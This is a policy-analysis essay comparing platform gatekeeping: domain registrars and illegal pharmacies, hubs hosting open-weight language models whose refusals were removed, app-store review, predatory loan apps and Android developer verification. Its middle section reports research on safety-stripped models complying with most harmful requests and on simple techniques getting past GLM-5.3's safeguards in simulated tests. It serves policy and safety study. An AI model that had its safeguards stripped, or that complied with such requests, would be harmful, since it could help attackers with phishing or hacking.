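LegitScript regularly reports illegal pharmacies to registrars and said in 2021 that it had helped suspend about 80,000 domain names since it began. Government efforts have been much smaller. In 2020, the FDA and another federal agency ran a 120-day trial in which three registries agreed to act on the FDA's reports of illegal opioid sales. The trial led to about 30 suspensions.

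NABP argues that suspending domain names is the best way to attack illegal pharmacies, citing a comparison of three sites that LegitScript reported in August 2021. The registrar suspended and locked the first site's domain name, and the site's estimated visits fell from at least 12,247 that month to no more than 28 in November. The second site stayed online, and its traffic rose by 68%. The third went offline for six weeks, then returned and soon regained its old traffic.

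This comparison of three sites shows that a suspension works only while it lasts, but it doesn't show that fewer people buy illegal drugs. A site is bound to lose visitors when its address stops working, and NABP acknowledges that it doesn't know how many of them went to another illegal pharmacy. NABP also says that a network collapses when it loses enough of its domain names at once, but comparing three sites can't test that. Levchenko and colleagues were much less hopeful about suspensions, partly because their earlier research had found that spammers adapted quickly when registrars acted.

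The two views may differ because sellers find customers in different ways. A spammer can put a new domain name in the next email, so losing the old one costs less than a dollar. But a seller who depends on search results has to build the new site's ranking from nothing. If illegal pharmacies have moved from spam to search, as NABP reports, a domain name is worth more to them now than it was in 2010.

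But a registrar that suspends illegal pharmacies loses paying customers to one that doesn't. NABP complains that this puts careful registrars at a competitive disadvantage, and that the industry won't change without government intervention. One American registrar advertised itself as the "Swiss Bank of Domains". In an undated report, LegitScript found that more than half of the illegal pharmacies it surveyed used Chinese registrars and 15% used an American one, so an American law on registrars would miss many of them. The law could reach further if it also bound registries, since moving to another registrar doesn't undo a registry's suspension.

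Banks, like registrars, earn fees from illegal pharmacies and so are tempted to keep serving them. But Visa and Mastercard can fine a careless bank or expel it from the network, and a bank has no comparable network to move to. By contrast, more than a thousand registrars compete for customers, and NABP describes their cooperation with outside experts as voluntary.

### Operation Meltdown

In February 2026, the DEA (2026) announced that the government had seized more than 200 domain names belonging to a criminal organisation based in India. The DEA, which had been investigating since 2022, accused the organisation's pharmacies of filling hundreds of thousands of orders without valid prescriptions and linked them to at least six fatal overdoses. The seizures covered less than 1% of the estimated number of illegal sites, so police action on this scale can't control the whole market, though it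 may stop an unusually dangerous network.

The DEA also arrested four people and took action against six registrations to handle controlled substances, suspending five of them immediately. The organisation depended on people inside the United States to move its drugs, and American authorities could reach those people even when the organisers were abroad.

### Cheaper imports

The rules that exclude dangerous sellers also exclude foreign pharmacies that sell genuine medicine. In a debate on the website CircleID (2015), Gabriel Levitt argued in 2017 that 45 million Americans had left a prescription unfilled the previous year because of its cost. He said that a few million a year bought real medicines from international online pharmacies, and that drug companies wanted to stop them. Levitt also had a commercial interest, because he ran PharmacyChecker, which compares such pharmacies' prices.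 Jeremy Malcolm, a digital-rights advocate, asked whether any foreign pharmacy that shipped to the United States, however safe, could pass LegitScript's checks.

A pharmacy that has a Canadian licence and fills real prescriptions generally fails NABP's three conditions when it sells to Americans. It breaks American law if it lacks a licence from the customer's state or ships a version of a drug that the FDA hasn't authorised. The 96% figure therefore counts these pharmacies together with sellers of fentanyl.

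LegitScript's 2016 count suggests that few sites belong in the safer group. About 95% of the failing sites sold prescription drugs without requiring a prescription, which leaves perhaps 1,400 to 1,700 that did not. But each of these may serve far more customers than a site that is one of a hundred copies of the same shop, so they could still account for a large share of the patients who lose access.

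The objection also concerns who enforces the rules. Drug companies made many of the complaints that led to the closure of pharmacies' bank accounts, and they lose sales to genuine cheap imports as well as to counterfeits. A card network that acts on their complaints has no particular reason to distinguish between the two. It could check whether a foreign pharmacy requires prescriptions and is licensed at home, but if it accepted such a pharmacy, it would still be processing sales that American law forbids.

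## Language models with their refusals removed

Most people who publish language models with their refusals removed give them away, so unlike unlicensed pharmacies, they don't depend on a bank. Copies that others have downloaded also keep working whatever happens to the publisher.

Anyone who can download a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, and free software makes this easy. Publishers of these modified models remove refusals on purpose and often advertise it in the model's name, unlike the makers of some specialist medical models, who weakened refusals by accident.

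### Producers, redistributors and app makers

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces these models from the people who make them to the programs that use them. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, then searched GitHub for software that used them.

| Stage | What 10a Labs found | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusals | 3,471 original models | At least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom published only one |
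| Compressing and re-uploading | 8,164 copies | At least 1,011 redistributors, three of whom made 52% of the copies |
| Building software | 1,643 applications | Various developers; 25% of the applications were classed as explicitly malicious |

Producers and redistributors are mostly different people, since only 24% of producers also redistribute. The largest redistributor lets users request models, and its request page has about 3,000 public discussions.

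Production sped up after a new tool automated the work in late 2025. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies still work because each is a complete model. They are stored under different accounts, often in different formats, and sometimes on different websites. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms.

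10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 copies per original, but they are unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals average just under two, and some presumably have none. Deleting an original with no copies could remove it from public view, at least until someone who had saved it re-uploaded it.

### Whether the redistributors are a bottleneck

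10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain. If a hub closed three redistributors' accounts, it would remove about half of the compressed copies, while closing the accounts of the 22 most prolific producers would remove only 31% of the originals. The second-largest redistributor and its 936 copies, 11% of the total, have disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. The researchers report that other copies of its models still exist elsewhere, but they don't say how many.

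But redistributors are much easier to replace than the banks that served illegal pharmacies. Compressing a model requires no licence, and about a thousand other accounts already do it. 10a Labs attributes the concentration to automation and teamwork. Closing the largest accounts would probably disrupt supply until others took over.

Closing a large redistributor's account would also remove many harmless models. One of the three largest redistributors has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them appear among the safety-stripped copies. A hub could delete those 364 and leave the account open, but it would have to identify them first.

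### What the counts leave uncertain

10a Labs used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidate repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

Errors matter most for the claim that 25% of the applications are malicious. That category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also the broader category of content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". A program for testing your own network can look much like one for breaking into somebody else's, so the true share could be higher or lower. The remaining 75% are ambiguous, and include general chatbots and document-processing programs.

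The applications are also mostly obscure. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and these applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each. The study covers only public code, so it can't show how many people use these programs or what criminals run in private.

Other studies give very different totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) bases its total on a search of Hugging Face for telltale words. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a more recent figure based on tags.

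| Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Originals published from January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" in their names, tags or descriptions, up to September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
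| Stokel-Walker | Models with tags indicating that someone had removed the safeguards, July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

Lin and colleagues' definition makes the largest difference. It includes Mistral 7B, a raw model that people have downloaded more than 19 million times, although its developer released it without safeguards and nobody removed any. The 3,471 originals are the closest figure to a count of distinct safety-stripped models, but they are repositories, and two repositories can hold the same model.

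Download figures are also hard to interpret, partly because the same person may download a model many times. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 repositories, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model. Sokhansanj's labels probably missed many compressed models. Models labeled as compressed made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, while the largest redistributor in 10a Labs' data had 21.5% of the downloads by itself. The 10.1% figure is therefore weak evidence against 10a Labs' emphasis on redistributors.

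### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj also tested whether the modified models behaved as their names implied, giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones and using GPT-5 to judge the answers. In 99.7% of 300 sampled answers, GPT-5's judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own.

The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. For harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing scam, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the models still worked after the modification.

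The 61-point gap only roughly measures the modification's effect. Most of the 20 models had no unmodified counterpart in the test. One of the five unmodified models was unusually compliant, at 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some requests were unsafe mainly under Chinese rules on subjects such as social stability, and ordinary models often answered those. The test also measured willingness to comply, so a response could count as compliant even if its instructions wouldn't work.

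### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model with its refusals removed can help with all three, but its maker may not have designed it for any of them, so it is unclear whether the policy prohibits it. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, interprets the policy as allowing Hugging Face to act against models outside the listed categories.

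Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face doesn't screen for uncensored models and acts only when users report them. According to the hub's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This makes the process transparent, but it may also prompt people to save a copy of the model before the hub decides what to do.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a powerful Chinese model, with its safeguards removed and a name indicating that it was for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders were still advertising models for offensive security, and one said its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one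 such model and left others.

If the name was the reason for the removal, an uploader could avoid the rule by choosing a blander name. Some pharmacies did something similar when they replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to avoid trademark complaints.

But a hub has an advantage over the FDA, because these uploaders label their models so that people can find them, whereas supplement sellers hide the drug in the capsule. A hub could easily search for the labels. Uploaders would probably then stop using them, which would at least make the models harder to find.

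Hugging Face could then test the most popular models itself. It hosts more than two million models, far too many to test individually, but 20 accounts were responsible for 85.8% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked. Sokhansanj ran all 25 models in the compliance test on one rented machine. A test would show whether a model refuses, but Hugging Face would still have to decide whether to host models that never refuse.

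GitHub is more explicit about what it permits. It allows "dual-use" security content, which is useful to both defenders and attackers, because it considers publishing such material a net benefit to the security community. It may restrict access to the material in rare cases of widespread abuse.

In September 2026, the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $11.9 billion, plus roughly $1 billion to retain staff, and expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Nvidia can pay damages and has a reputation to protect, so in these respects it is more accountable than most uploaders. But it sells the chips that run open-weight models, and it warned that government limits on open-source or Chinese models could hurt the business. In July, Nvidia had signed an open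 letter supporting open weights with more than 200 other organisations.

### Companies that sell access openly

An anonymous, unpaid uploader has little to lose except an account that may take minutes to replace. Some companies, however, now use a public brand to sell access to models with their refusals removed. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* that one company launched a subscription in September 2026. On its website, the company offers one such model, a modified GLM-5.3, to security testers, content-moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors.

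This company is easier to hold to account than an uploader because it has paying customers and a brand to lose, and it depends on other companies to reach those customers and collect payment. It runs the model on servers, so it could monitor requests and ban an abuser. It sells tools that let business customers set their own rules and audit what the model does. But it advertises "zero retention by default", so it may have no record to give investigators after an attack.

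Hosted access also means users don't need their own hardware. Few people own machines that can run the largest open-weight models, so most have little use for a free download of one. But in October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through the routing company OpenRouter.

The commercial and anonymous parts of the market also supply each other. 10a Labs describes another company that sells both mainstream and uncensored models. The company commissioned a safety-stripped model from a well-known producer, and redistributors then made 73 copies of it. On GitHub, 77 projects use either that model or the company's API, and at least one of them imitates a chatbot for criminals. A court could order the company to stop selling the model, but the company couldn't recall the copies.

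### How capable the models are

Many safety-stripped models are small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries had between three and eight billion parameters, a size that runs on a good laptop. Models this small can write a convincing scam email but are far less capable than the best models at complex attacks on computer systems. The greatest danger comes from the strongest open-weight models, and it depends largely on how far those models lag behind the leading private ones.

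In mid-2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as leading private models released four to seven months earlier, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI tested the models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks on computer networks.

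The most capable of these open-weight models was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it matched private models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found similar gaps of four months in hacking and six months in overall ability.

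In April 2026, two private models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match them.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview on at least one test. Anthropic had both models try to build attacks on known browser flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By then, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. By Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much worse at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

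Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

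Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models private, so it benefits if people see open weights as dangerous. But AISI and CAISI, which don't compete with Z.ai, also found a short gap for the previous model.

Uploaders who remove a model's refusals add less harm when the original rarely refuses. With its safety restrictions removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests, but the original was already easy to persuade to comply. The stripped copy saves an attacker some effort without adding much new ability. Uploaders matter more when the original developer has done careful safety training, because there are more safeguards to remove.

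So far, there is little public sign of the attacks that Anthropic's warning might lead people to expect. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. Lambert argued that this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and investigators can't easily tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

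### Why some people want models that don't refuse

Security workers have perhaps the strongest reason to use models with their refusals removed. To find out whether a flaw is dangerous, a tester often has to build a working attack, which a cautious model refuses to do. Anthropic accepts this need. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

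Vetted access is safer than a public download, but it favours organisations that the developer already knows. A volunteer who maintains widely used software, or a security team in a country the developer doesn't serve, may not qualify. People who download a model can also keep using it if the company changes its policy.

Refusals also get in the way of ordinary work. Llama Guard blocked about 7% of harmless clinical questions in the MedHarm study, and a novelist or a content moderator may have the same problem. The developer of one tool for removing refusals, who regards them as censorship, told Stokel-Walker, "It turns a model into an answering machine." But for people doing such work, a model that refuses less often would be enough, even if it still refused to help with a nerve agent.

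Privacy is a stronger argument for open weights than for removing refusals. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open-weight models because no data returns to the developer, and this is true whether or not a model's refusals have been removed. Someone who wants to discuss a medical problem without leaving a record needs a model with its refusals removed only if the original refuses to discuss it.

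Research is a similar case. Some safety research, including work at AISI, requires access to a model's weights, and researchers may need to study what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. But they could usually remove the refusals themselves and keep the modified version private. The public copies mainly help students and independent researchers who lack the time or equipment to make their own.

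### Whether criminals would manage anyway

People often defend hosting these models by arguing that determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves. This is true, and the argument becomes more persuasive as the tools for removing refusals improve. A government hacking team or an organised criminal group doesn't need a model that someone else has modified.

But people who could do the work often don't bother. In 10a Labs' data, developers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, as a popular catalogue of ready-to-run models matured and before the tool that sped up production appeared. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned that catalogue, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because the catalogue offered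 it by default.

These developers generally chose whichever model was easiest to install, although many could probably have modified one themselves. The timing suggests that convenience affects how many people build on safety-stripped models, but it doesn't prove that the catalogue caused the growth, since open-weight models also improved over the same period. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there is a gap between what determined criminals can do and offering the models to everyone without restriction.

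Removing public copies would therefore hinder impulsive or unskilled users most. Lin and colleagues found that experienced members of underground forums guide newcomers and share scripts, so some of those users would still get help. Others would pay for a hosted service.

Even a temporary obstacle has some value in cybersecurity. AISI describes the months between a private model and its open-weight equivalent as time for defenders to prepare. If copies of a well-protected model with the refusals removed took longer to appear or were harder to find, software makers would have more time to fix flaws. By June 2026, however, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies seemed to have concluded that nobody could restrict models' cyber abilities to well-meaning users, according to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026).

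### Training that resists removal

Developers can't yet reliably train refusals that survive tampering. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" by anyone with the weights, and concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining methods could reduce the risk.

Refusals may be harder to remove from some models than from others. Microsoft's Phi family made up 3.5% of the uncensored models in Sokhansanj's data before March 2025 and only 1.4% afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's specialised training may embed the safeguards more deeply, but did not test this. Uploaders may simply have preferred other models.

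Filtering dangerous material out of the training data resists harmful fine-tuning better than refusals do. It suits subjects such as chemical weapons, where few customers need the details. It suits hacking much less well, because a model learns to find security flaws partly by learning to read and write code, and a developer can't remove that knowledge without making the model worse at programming.

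## App stores that review products before sale

Many small AI providers reach the public through Apple's and Google's app stores. Both companies review every app before they list it, whereas Hugging Face mostly waits for someone to report a model. After the review, they still have more power over the seller than a model hub, a registrar or even a bank does. Apple largely controls what people can install on an iPhone, Google can block an app on most Android phones, and both companies handle customers' payments.

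### From enrolment to removal

A developer first has to open an account. In 2025, Apple refused more than 138,000 enrolments that it considered fraudulent, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google verifies the identity of developers who want to use its store, Google Play.

The developer then submits the app, and automated tools examine it. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. Apple's software compares a new app with existing ones, looks for malicious patterns and flags suspicious changes in updates. Human reviewers at both companies use these results to decide where to look more closely. They have many apps to review, partly because AI coding tools have made apps much quicker to write. Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025.

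Apple and Google keep checking apps after they go on sale. Google rechecks published apps, and its Play Protect scanner examines the apps on people's phones, including those installed from outside Google's store. Apple can hide an app from search results, remove it or close the developer's account. Closing the account cuts off both new customers and payments through the store.

Like Amazon's testing rule, app review relies on a sample that the seller supplies, which may differ from what customers later get. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as harmless products, such as puzzles or calculators, and were then changed to defraud people. The maker of an AI app can change it without submitting an update, because the model usually runs on a server.

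### Why rejections don't measure harm

Both companies publish yearly totals. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives Google's figures for three years.

| Store and year | Rejected before publication | Developer accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play, 2023 | 2.28 million apps | 333,000 |
| Google Play, 2024 | 2.36 million apps | 158,000 |
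| Google Play, 2025 | Over 1.75 million apps | Over 80,000 |
| Apple, 2025 | Over 2 million submissions | 193,000 |

These totals don't show how many harmful apps got through. If Google's 1.75 million rejections in 2025 were 99% of the bad apps submitted, about 18,000 got through, but if they were only 70%, 750,000 did.

The decline in rejections is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that fewer malicious apps are reaching review. Google credits developer verification and other checks with discouraging bad actors, and Mobile Marketing Reads interprets the decline the same way. But rejections would also fall if bad actors got better at passing review, or if Google's new pre-submission checks led honest developers to fix small mistakes earlier.

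Many rejections have little to do with harm. Apple rejected about 443,000 submissions over privacy, 371,000 as spam, copies or otherwise misleading, and 22,000 for hidden features. Together these make up about 40% of its 2 million rejections. Apple's guidelines cover quality as well as safety, and a developer can correct a rejected app and resubmit it.

To measure what gets through review, outsiders have to test apps already on sale, as chemists did with supplements. Journalists and researchers have found apps for making fake nude images in both stores this way, but a list of bad apps doesn't give a failure rate. Researchers have come closest to measuring one with loan apps, where the store's rules are precise enough to check automatically.

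### Loan apps in India and Kenya

Loan apps offer small, quick loans to people who have trouble borrowing from a bank, and many collect far more information than a lender needs. An Android app has to ask for permission to read a phone's contacts, call records or photos, and some loan apps ask as soon as the borrower opens them. If the borrower falls behind, the lender uses the contacts to shame the borrower. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) reproduces a message telling one borrower's contacts that he was a criminal on the run. It also cites reports of suicides among borrowers in India, Pakistan and the Philippines.

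Between April 2021 and July 2022, Google reviewed roughly 3,500 to 4,000 loan apps already in its store in India and suspended or removed more than 2,500 of them, or around two-thirds, according to the Indian Ministry of Finance's *Illegal Loan Apps* (2024). Google may have started with the most suspicious apps, but its first review had still let many into the store that it later suspended or removed.

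In August 2022, a Google executive said the company had removed more than 2,000 loan apps in India since January (Jose, 2022, *Google Removes More Than 2000 Loan Apps On Safety Concerns*). The executive thought the problem had "peaked" (Udayavani, *Google removes over 2,000 loan apps from India Play Store*).

Google began to check who the lender was as well as what the app did. In India it now allows only apps from regulated lenders or their partners. The central bank listed 442 apps that regulated lenders used, and the government passed the list to Google. Google could then refuse an app that wasn't on the list without proving that the app harassed anyone, much as a retailer could refuse an unlisted supplement under Senator Durbin's bill.

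Kenya is also among the seven countries where Google requires loan apps to prove that they comply with local licensing rules. But Kenya's public register lists the licensed companies but not their apps. Akanji and colleagues had to search for each company's apps by hand, and a borrower who wanted to check an unfamiliar app would have to find out which company offers it and then look for that company in the register.

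Removals in India continued after the executive's statement. More than 2,200 further loan apps came off the store from September 2022 to August 2023. At most about 1,500 apps had survived the earlier review, so at least 700 of those removed later must have been new or escaped that review. Some were probably old lenders using new names, but the number can't be determined from the ministry's figures, which don't identify the owners.

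Removed apps can also remain available outside the store. Akanji and colleagues note that lenders distribute many apps through their own websites, social media and unofficial download sites. The researchers looked for apps that regulators had struck off and obtained some from three such sites, and others from a research archive that borrowers would be unlikely to use.

The same study provides an independent measurement, unlike the companies' totals. In July 2025, the team collected 342 loan apps available on Google Play that regulators in Kenya, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines had approved. Google's policy forbids loan apps from requesting any of eight permissions, including access to contacts, photos and precise location. Every Android app comes with a file listing the permissions it may request, so software can check that list against the policy.

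Of the 342 apps, 147 (43%) requested something that Google prohibits, and 141 broke national rules. A request doesn't prove that a lender misused the data. But when the researchers ran suspect apps and watched what they sent, 37 transmitted sensitive data before the user had registered. The offending apps had more than 300 million installs in total. After the researchers reported their findings, Google removed 93 apps.

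The 43% failure rate applies to one risky type of app, not the whole store, and only to lenders that regulators had approved. Unlicensed lenders may well be worse. These violations were also the easiest to catch, because the forbidden request was written in a file that Google already had. A licence requirement lets the store identify the lender, but someone still has to check what the app does.

The researchers left India out of the study because they found no public register of Indian lending apps, so the study can't show how well Google's rule has worked there. They did find that India's rules differ from Google's. For example, India forbids lenders to read a borrower's call records, but Google's list of eight permissions forbidden to loan apps doesn't include access to them. The researchers want Google to lengthen its list, and regulators to run automated checks before they approve an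 app and periodically afterwards.

### Android's new identity check

iPhone owners have few ways to install an app from outside Apple's store. Android owners have always been able to download one from a website or another store, which is known as sideloading. Google is now extending identity checks to these apps too. A developer has to show government identification and pay $25, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026), and must register each app. The timetable below combines the plan in Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, with the later announcements in Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

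| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Registration opens to all developers |
| August 2026 | Google launches accounts for hobbyists and a way for users to bypass the check |
| 30 September 2026 | The check takes effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven stores |
| January 2027 | Google begins extending the check to all countries, starting with the same seven stores |
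| The following months | The check spreads to every source of apps |

The seven stores are Google Play and those of six phone makers, including Samsung and Xiaomi. The check applies to "certified" devices, meaning phones that come with Google's services. According to one estimate in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026), these devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. The check covers phones running versions as old as Android 7, released in 2016.

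So far the check covers only apps from established stores, and Google had already identified most of the developers on its own. The check is mainly meant for apps from websites and chat messages, but its effect on those has not yet been tested.

Users will still be able to install unregistered apps. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps. The user finds a setting in the phone's developer options, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. Programmers can skip the wait by installing the app from a computer (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*).

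Google designed the delay to stop scammers who talk a frightened victim through installing a fake banking app while keeping them on the phone. It will probably work less well against predatory lenders, because a borrower who badly wants the money may be willing to wait a day. Borrowers who then choose "indefinitely" will never have to wait again.

Google's main argument for the identity check is that it stops banned people from returning anonymously. In the earlier worked example, removal no longer deterred an owner who could easily return. How much the check helps depends on how hard it is to get a second identity. A lender with a dozen employees could use each one's identity documents to register again, and scammers can pay strangers to register for them. Even so, an account that requires a $25 fee and a real person's name is harder to replace than one that requires neither.

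Pogorelec reports that, by Google's count, registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs, so most users will probably notice no change. But the figure is of little use for predicting how the rule will affect scammers or volunteers, because popular apps dominate the total and a volunteer's app with 300 users barely affects it.

The check also doesn't cover model files, which are data rather than apps. Someone could download a model with its safeguards removed from a hub and open it in a general-purpose program for running models, whose developer may have registered and done nothing wrong.

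### What independent developers object to

F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source apps, predicted in 2025 that the rule would end the project in its existing form. It reviews each app's published source code and usually builds the app itself, so users can check that the app matches the code. Volunteers write many of the apps, and F-Droid says it can't require them to register with Google. It also says it doesn't want to register the apps in its own name, because that would effectively take over the exclusive right to distribute them.

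Mehta (2026) reports in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* that F-Droid was still operating in September 2026 and was about to release its biggest update in a decade. The prediction could still prove right, because the check hasn't reached F-Droid yet. Google has published instructions for registering apps from open-source stores, but they help only if the developers are willing to follow them.

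In February 2026, about 40 organisations, including F-Droid, the Tor Project and the Free Software Foundation, signed an open letter against the plan. The software company Nextcloud (2026) published the letter in full. It points out that some developers can't register because sanctions prevent Google from dealing with people in their country. Others write tools for evading censorship in places where writing them is a crime, and would take a serious risk by giving anyone their name.

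As a concession, Google lets students and hobbyists open an account without identification or a fee and share their apps with up to 50 devices, raised from an earlier limit of 20. That is enough for a family's shopping list app, but not for a volunteer's privacy tool with 10,000 users.

The letter also argues that Android's existing protections are enough, and that Google has presented no evidence to the contrary. Google found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside its store in 2025, and Play Protect blocked 266 million risky attempts to install apps. These figures could be evidence that scanning works, but they also suggest that people who make malicious apps can keep producing new ones, which is a reason to act against the makers as well as the apps. Google hasn't shown how many of the 27 million apps came from people it could have banned, and that number would do more than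 the other figures to settle whether the existing protections are enough.

### The costs of private gatekeeping

Any store that bans this many developers will ban some by mistake. If 1% of the 193,000 accounts that Apple closed in 2025 belonged to honest developers, nearly 2,000 honest developers lost access to the store. The true rate could be higher or lower, and neither Apple's nor Google's annual summary gives it. According to the open letter, Google's existing reviews are opaque and hard to appeal. An Android developer whom Google wrongly bans can currently offer the app elsewhere. If the ban also cancelled the developer's registration, there would be no ordinary way to install the app on a certified phone.

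Apple and Google also have money at stake, since both take a share of many payments. The ACLU of Maine recalls that Apple banned the popular game Fortnite while fighting its maker, Epic Games, over that share. Epic had broken Apple's payment rules, so the ban wasn't arbitrary, but it protected Apple's income and had no obvious safety benefit for users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, notes that Google announced its identity check while fighting a court order that would stop it from punishing developers who use rival stores. The check gives Google some control over apps in those stores and information about what its competitors sell.

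None of this shows that safety is a pretext. The loan apps did real harm, and Google lost whatever it earned from the ones it removed. But outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to a particular decision, and Google will soon make such decisions for its rivals' stores as well as its own.

Governments can use the same power. GreatFire, which campaigns against Chinese censorship, reports that Apple has long kept independent news outlets, secure messaging apps and tools for avoiding surveillance out of its store in China. Apple also removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration agents, at least partly because of threats from the US government. EFF says that Google quickly and voluntarily did the same.

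EFF worries that the identity check's database of nearly every Android developer would be an obvious target for such demands. This is hard to avoid, because a court order that lets a harassed borrower find out who runs a loan app would work equally well for a government looking for whoever made an app it dislikes. Google could keep less information or resist more requests, but a register that protected every developer from every government wouldn't help victims much.

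Competition law can limit this control. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has forced Apple to allow other app marketplaces on iPhones in Europe. The European Pirate Party (2026) argues that Google's identity check breaks the same law because it ends anonymous distribution through normal channels and favours Google's own store, though regulators may disagree.

When users can install apps from more places, they have more choice, and Apple and Google have less power to abuse. Removal from a store also becomes a weaker threat, because a banned seller can move to another one, much as illegal pharmacies move between domain registrars.

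A shared identity check could in principle preserve both competition and deterrence. Stores would compete for developers, and a developer caught committing fraud in one store would have trouble starting again in another. Google's version comes close, but Google runs both the check and one of the competing stores. Giving the register to an independent body would remove that conflict of interest. It wouldn't satisfy EFF, which objects to the database itself, or help developers who can't safely give their names to anyone.

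## Nudification services and the image models behind them

A nudification service uses AI to turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image, usually without that person's consent. Many services now make short videos too. A UNICEF survey put the number of children targeted in 11 countries at 1.2 million (reported in Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Some services sell apps through Apple's and Google's stores, but many others are websites, which no app store reviews. City attorneys, card processors, advertising platforms and legislators have all tried to stop the trade, so their methods can be compared.

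### Where the models come from

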